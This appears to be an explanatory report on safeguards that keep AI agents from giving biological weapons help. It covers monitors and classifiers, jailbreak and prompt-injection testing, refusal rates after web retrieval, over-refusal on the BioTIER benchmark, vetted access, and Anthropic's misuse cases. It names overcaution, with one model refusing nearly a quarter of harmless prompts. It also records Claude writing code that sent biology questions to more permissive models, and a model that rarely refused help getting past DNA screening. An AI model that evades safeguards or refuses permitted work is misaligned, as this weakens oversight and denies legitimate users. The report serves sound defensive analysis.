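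Queries can reveal more about a user's purpose than the choice of site, though often not enough. In the synthesiser repair, someone who saw only a search for a part number could not have told what the owner was doing. OpenAI's monitoring software for ChatGPT agent checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation that tested the agent before launch, thought it helpful that the software also monitors the agent's reasoning, where the user's intention may be clearer.

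OpenAI's published measures for the text of web pages mainly target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a page. In tests of deep research, such attacks worked 2% to 19% of the time before OpenAI added its protections and less than 3% of the time afterwards. These protections would not stop a page of accurate but hazardous biology, because it contains no hidden instructions. OpenAI doesn't say whether the check on tool calls covers the returned page as well as the outgoing request.

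### Checks on answers and accounts

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use biology. A separate, fast classifier screens every conversation for biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether answers in the flagged conversations are too hazardous to show.

| Safeguard | Test material | Hazardous or relevant cases handled correctly | Share of flags that were correct |
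|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Difficult prompts from specialists | 87.9% | – |
| Safety training | Risky prompts resembling real use | 96.9% | – |
| Biology classifier | Conversations resembling real use | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the safeguards failed independently, the share of difficult prompts that led to an unsafe answer and got past both checks would be

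P(unsafe answer reaches the user) = (1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%

This estimate is rough because OpenAI measured the figures on different material, and a prompt that fools the agent may also be more likely to fool the monitor. But it shows why OpenAI emphasizes its expectation that an attacker would need the model for weeks or months. At this rate, someone who asked 50 hazardous questions would get about one unsafe answer and set off many warnings. OpenAI can then ban the account and, in extreme cases, inform the police.

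A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any question. It would make this calculation worthless, because someone who had one would succeed nearly every time. The UK AI Security Institute, which could read OpenAI's policy text and the monitor's reasoning, found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven but accepts that people may find others. Sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates also tried to get hazardous answers, and 16 of their 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that relying so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use created a possible single point of failure.

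To test its account checks, OpenAI ran two days of the specialists' traffic through them. The checks flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. This suggests the checks can catch people who persistently ask for hazardous material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many ordinary biologists they would also flag. Browsing can also leak hazardous text, which may appear briefly in the steps the agent shows while it works, even if the monitor blocks the final answer. OpenAI thinks this text is unlikely to be detailed enough to matter.

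OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helped novices more than search engines did. Most participants had scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on making a biological threat, one with search engines but no AI and the other with the agent. On the quiz about a toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the quiz about a bacterium, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. Given the published margins of error, the true gain could be as large as about 15 points on the toxin quiz and 11 on the bacterium quiz.

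OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, its threshold for a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Because the test was one-sided, testing for an effect smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The quizzes are reasonable evidence against a large benefit, though not against a moderate one. They don't show how much the safeguards contributed to this result, because nobody used the agent without them. OpenAI also cites the quizzes as evidence that people are unlikely to gather hazardous information gradually, through harmless-looking questions in separate sessions, but an hour is too short to test that.

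### Refusals after reading web pages

Safety training mostly prepares a model to judge a user's request, and several studies have found that models refuse less often once they have read retrieved pages. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested four small open-weight models and GPT-4o mini. On one set of harmful requests, the models' average refusal rate fell from 97% without search to 78% with one of the web agents. On a second set, it fell from 84% to 61%. Instructions to consider safety before searching and again before answering raised the rates to 86% and 70%, recovering less than half of the loss.

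*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found an effect of similar size in eight open-weight models. The share of answers rated at least 3 on a five-point scale of harmfulness rose from 28.7% without a web page to 47.1% with a relevant one. Pages on unrelated subjects had almost no effect. Pages that warned against the harmful act also raised the average rating, though by less than pages that encouraged it. The warning pages often lacked the harmful details, which suggests that reading about the subject led the models to reveal more of their stored knowledge.

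With the warning pages, the average rating rose by less than 0.1 points for the well-protected commercial models GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.45 for the open-weight models. The ratings of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, so the current effect could be smaller.

The same experiments suggest that companies should focus on filtering answers rather than web pages. A filter that judged pages by their content alone left 75% of them unflagged, including most of those that directly enabled harm. A filter on the answers reduced the share of harmful answers to 5.1% with retrieval and 3.6% without it, but it also wrongly blocked between a fifth and a quarter of harmless answers, which a working biologist would notice.

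### Refusing hazardous questions without blocking ordinary biology

A model that refused every question about biology would be safe but of no use to a biologist. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests both whether models refuse dangerous questions and whether they answer harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses 542 prompts written by 15 specialists and divided into three sets. The first set has 249 prompts on the small part of biology that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the second has 149 on dual-use research that verified scientists may need. A model should refuse both sets for general users. It should answer the remaining 144 prompts, which cover harmless biology, including harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

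Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused 96.4% of the hazardous and dual-use prompts, the highest rate among 52 models, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest rate. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the prompts it should have refused.

The rarer hazardous questions are, the more harmless questions a model refuses for each hazardous one it stops. If one biology question in 1,000 were hazardous, a model with Sonnet 4.6's refusal rates would refuse about 245 harmless questions for every hazardous one it stopped. Real users would probably see fewer needless refusals, because BioTIER deliberately includes many harmless questions close to the boundary with hazardous ones, and Claude tended to refuse those.

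Some evidence suggests that a company can target refusals more narrowly. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct refusals rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. Marshall and colleagues also found that one hazardous theme, which they don't name, accounted for over 40% of the four most cautious models' failures to refuse prompts they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. A company could close a gap like that without changing how its model handles the rest of biology.

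One company's better safeguards do little if a comparable model answers freely. In BioTIER, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. But BioTIER doesn't measure whether the answers were right, and an older, permissive model may give many wrong ones. It also tests models without tools, and the studies of retrieved pages suggest that the same models might refuse less with a browser.

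### Access for vetted users

Companies often can't tell from the wording of a dual-use question whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker wrote it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that companies should give dual-use answers only to users they have verified. That could reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals. Marshall and colleagues recommend verified access for their dual-use set, with oversight by the scientist's institution. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it was building a programme that would give vetted customers detailed answers to dual-use questions while still refusing any help with weapons.

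*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own staff. Providers of biological AI tools would also compare the tools' output with known dangerous sequences and look for activity that doesn't fit a scientist's declared research. Institutions could begin without a new law. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same principle to tools that can, for example, predict how easily a new virus will spread. But people can share passwords, and as Marshall and colleagues point out, verifying someone's identity does not reveal their intentions.

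Other proposals would restrict the material itself, because other people can use data left on the web to undo a developer's filtering, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), wants legitimate researchers to keep their access to virology data but opposes posting it anonymously. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif reports growing support among experts for managed access to human-pathogen data that could be used to train high-risk models.

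A gated database would also keep its contents from browsing agents. Gating would work best for new data that nobody has copied elsewhere, and it may become less effective as agents improve. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools using public papers, documentation and open-source software.

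### What monitoring has caught

In September 2026, Anthropic published what it believes is the first evidence from an AI company of possible misuse of its own models for biological weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology cases among the operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all five, people had got around the company's ban on use from certain countries.

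| Research | Claude's part | Effect of the biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Later edited research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for weeks | Confined the user to weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
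| A collection of venom toxins, intended for new medicines | Helped build the collection and software to optimise the molecules | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

The safeguards let the last three projects proceed partly because Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from recreating known weapons, and these were trained scientists working on projects with plausible medical uses. The stated aim of the orthopoxvirus proposal was to weaken a virus. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably detect intent in such work and that the most advanced biological abilities should be available only through trusted-user programmes. If those programmes relied on institutions to vet users, an institution running a worrying project could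 vouch for its own staff.

The chikungunya case also shows that a ban may achieve little. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

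Anthropic does not describe web search in any of the five cases. In the bird flu case, it says the researcher drew on Claude's knowledge of the scientific literature, which suggests Claude used stored knowledge but doesn't rule out search. Public sources played a clearer part elsewhere in the report. A user in China had Claude help collect intelligence on microwave weapons from more than a dozen open and commercial databases. A Russian procurement manager combined Claude with browser agents that gathered prices and supplier links for about 40 items per tender.

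Such records show what people attempted, but to show uplift, Anthropic would also need to know how the same scientists would have done without Claude and whether the research succeeded. Anthropic judged that Claude gave the bird flu researcher limited, mostly clerical help, but that is an investigator's estimate with no comparison group. Anthropic also selected notable cases from those it detected. Some of the traffic went through services that keep no record of conversations, so the true number of attempts could be much higher. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

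Specialists disagree about how alarming the cases are. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called its findings "chilling" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz replies that the pathogens are current public health threats, that armies also study disease to protect their troops, and that nobody can tell from these facts whether a weapons programme was involved. Scientists may have hidden their location simply to use the best tools. Koblentz's caution fits the published evidence better, since Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions and does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Anthropic says the cases are evidence of state-linked research groups evading its controls, "not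 of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the disclosure but noted that Anthropic's efforts were voluntary. No American law required the company to build the classifier or publish what it found.

### Is it pointless to block a public page?

Stopping a model from opening a single web page is mostly pointless if anyone can open that page in an ordinary browser. A user who knows the address can copy the text into the chat, so the block delays them by only a minute.

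An agent often helps most by saving labour. Suppose a project needs information from 60 papers scattered among 600 candidates, and a person takes ten minutes to assess each candidate and an hour to read each useful one. The search takes 100 hours and the reading another 60. An agent might do a rough version of both in an afternoon. Blocking one page barely reduces the time saved, but a model that refuses to search for, combine and explain the hazardous material leaves the user with all 160 hours of work. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly names help with searching the literature as part of the most immediate misuse risk.

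OpenAI already applies this reasoning to personal information. It trains its models not to reveal a private person's home address, even when the address is online. On hand-written test prompts, its deep research agent followed the privacy policy 96% of the time with its protections and 69% of the time without them. A determined stalker can still search by hand, but few people would argue that this is a reason for the agent to help.

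Saving labour matters most to people who can do the rest of the job, such as an experienced team slowed down by reading. Most of the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial could not do the rest. A broad refusal would also deny legitimate researchers, who far outnumber attackers, the same 160-hour saving. The labour argument therefore supports narrow refusals with exceptions for vetted scientists, and it is weaker wherever a user can switch to a permissive model, as the chikungunya platform did.

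### Controls on materials

Some controls can work even against an attacker who has found all the information. Many biological projects need custom DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The US National Academies describe DNA synthesis as the point where digital designs become physical. This screening works the same way whether the customer got the design from an AI model or a library book.

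Screening also limits what better information is worth:

P(has a workable plan and the materials) = P(workable plan) × P(obtains the materials, given a plan)

Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of having a workable plan from 10% to 20%. If anyone with a plan could get the materials, AI would add 10 percentage points to the chance of having both. If screening kept nine out of ten attackers from getting the materials, AI would add only one point, although it would still double the chance, from 1% to 2%.

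Screening software is better at recognising known threats than new ones. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that current AI models can design genetic sequences that evade screening. A chatbot might also help a customer get past the checks, so OpenAI requires ChatGPT agent to always refuse such requests. This protection can fail, at least before release, because an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them.

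Screening helps only if suppliers do it, and it doesn't stop people who already have the organism. Anthropic thought the bird flu research group probably had samples of the virus in its laboratory.
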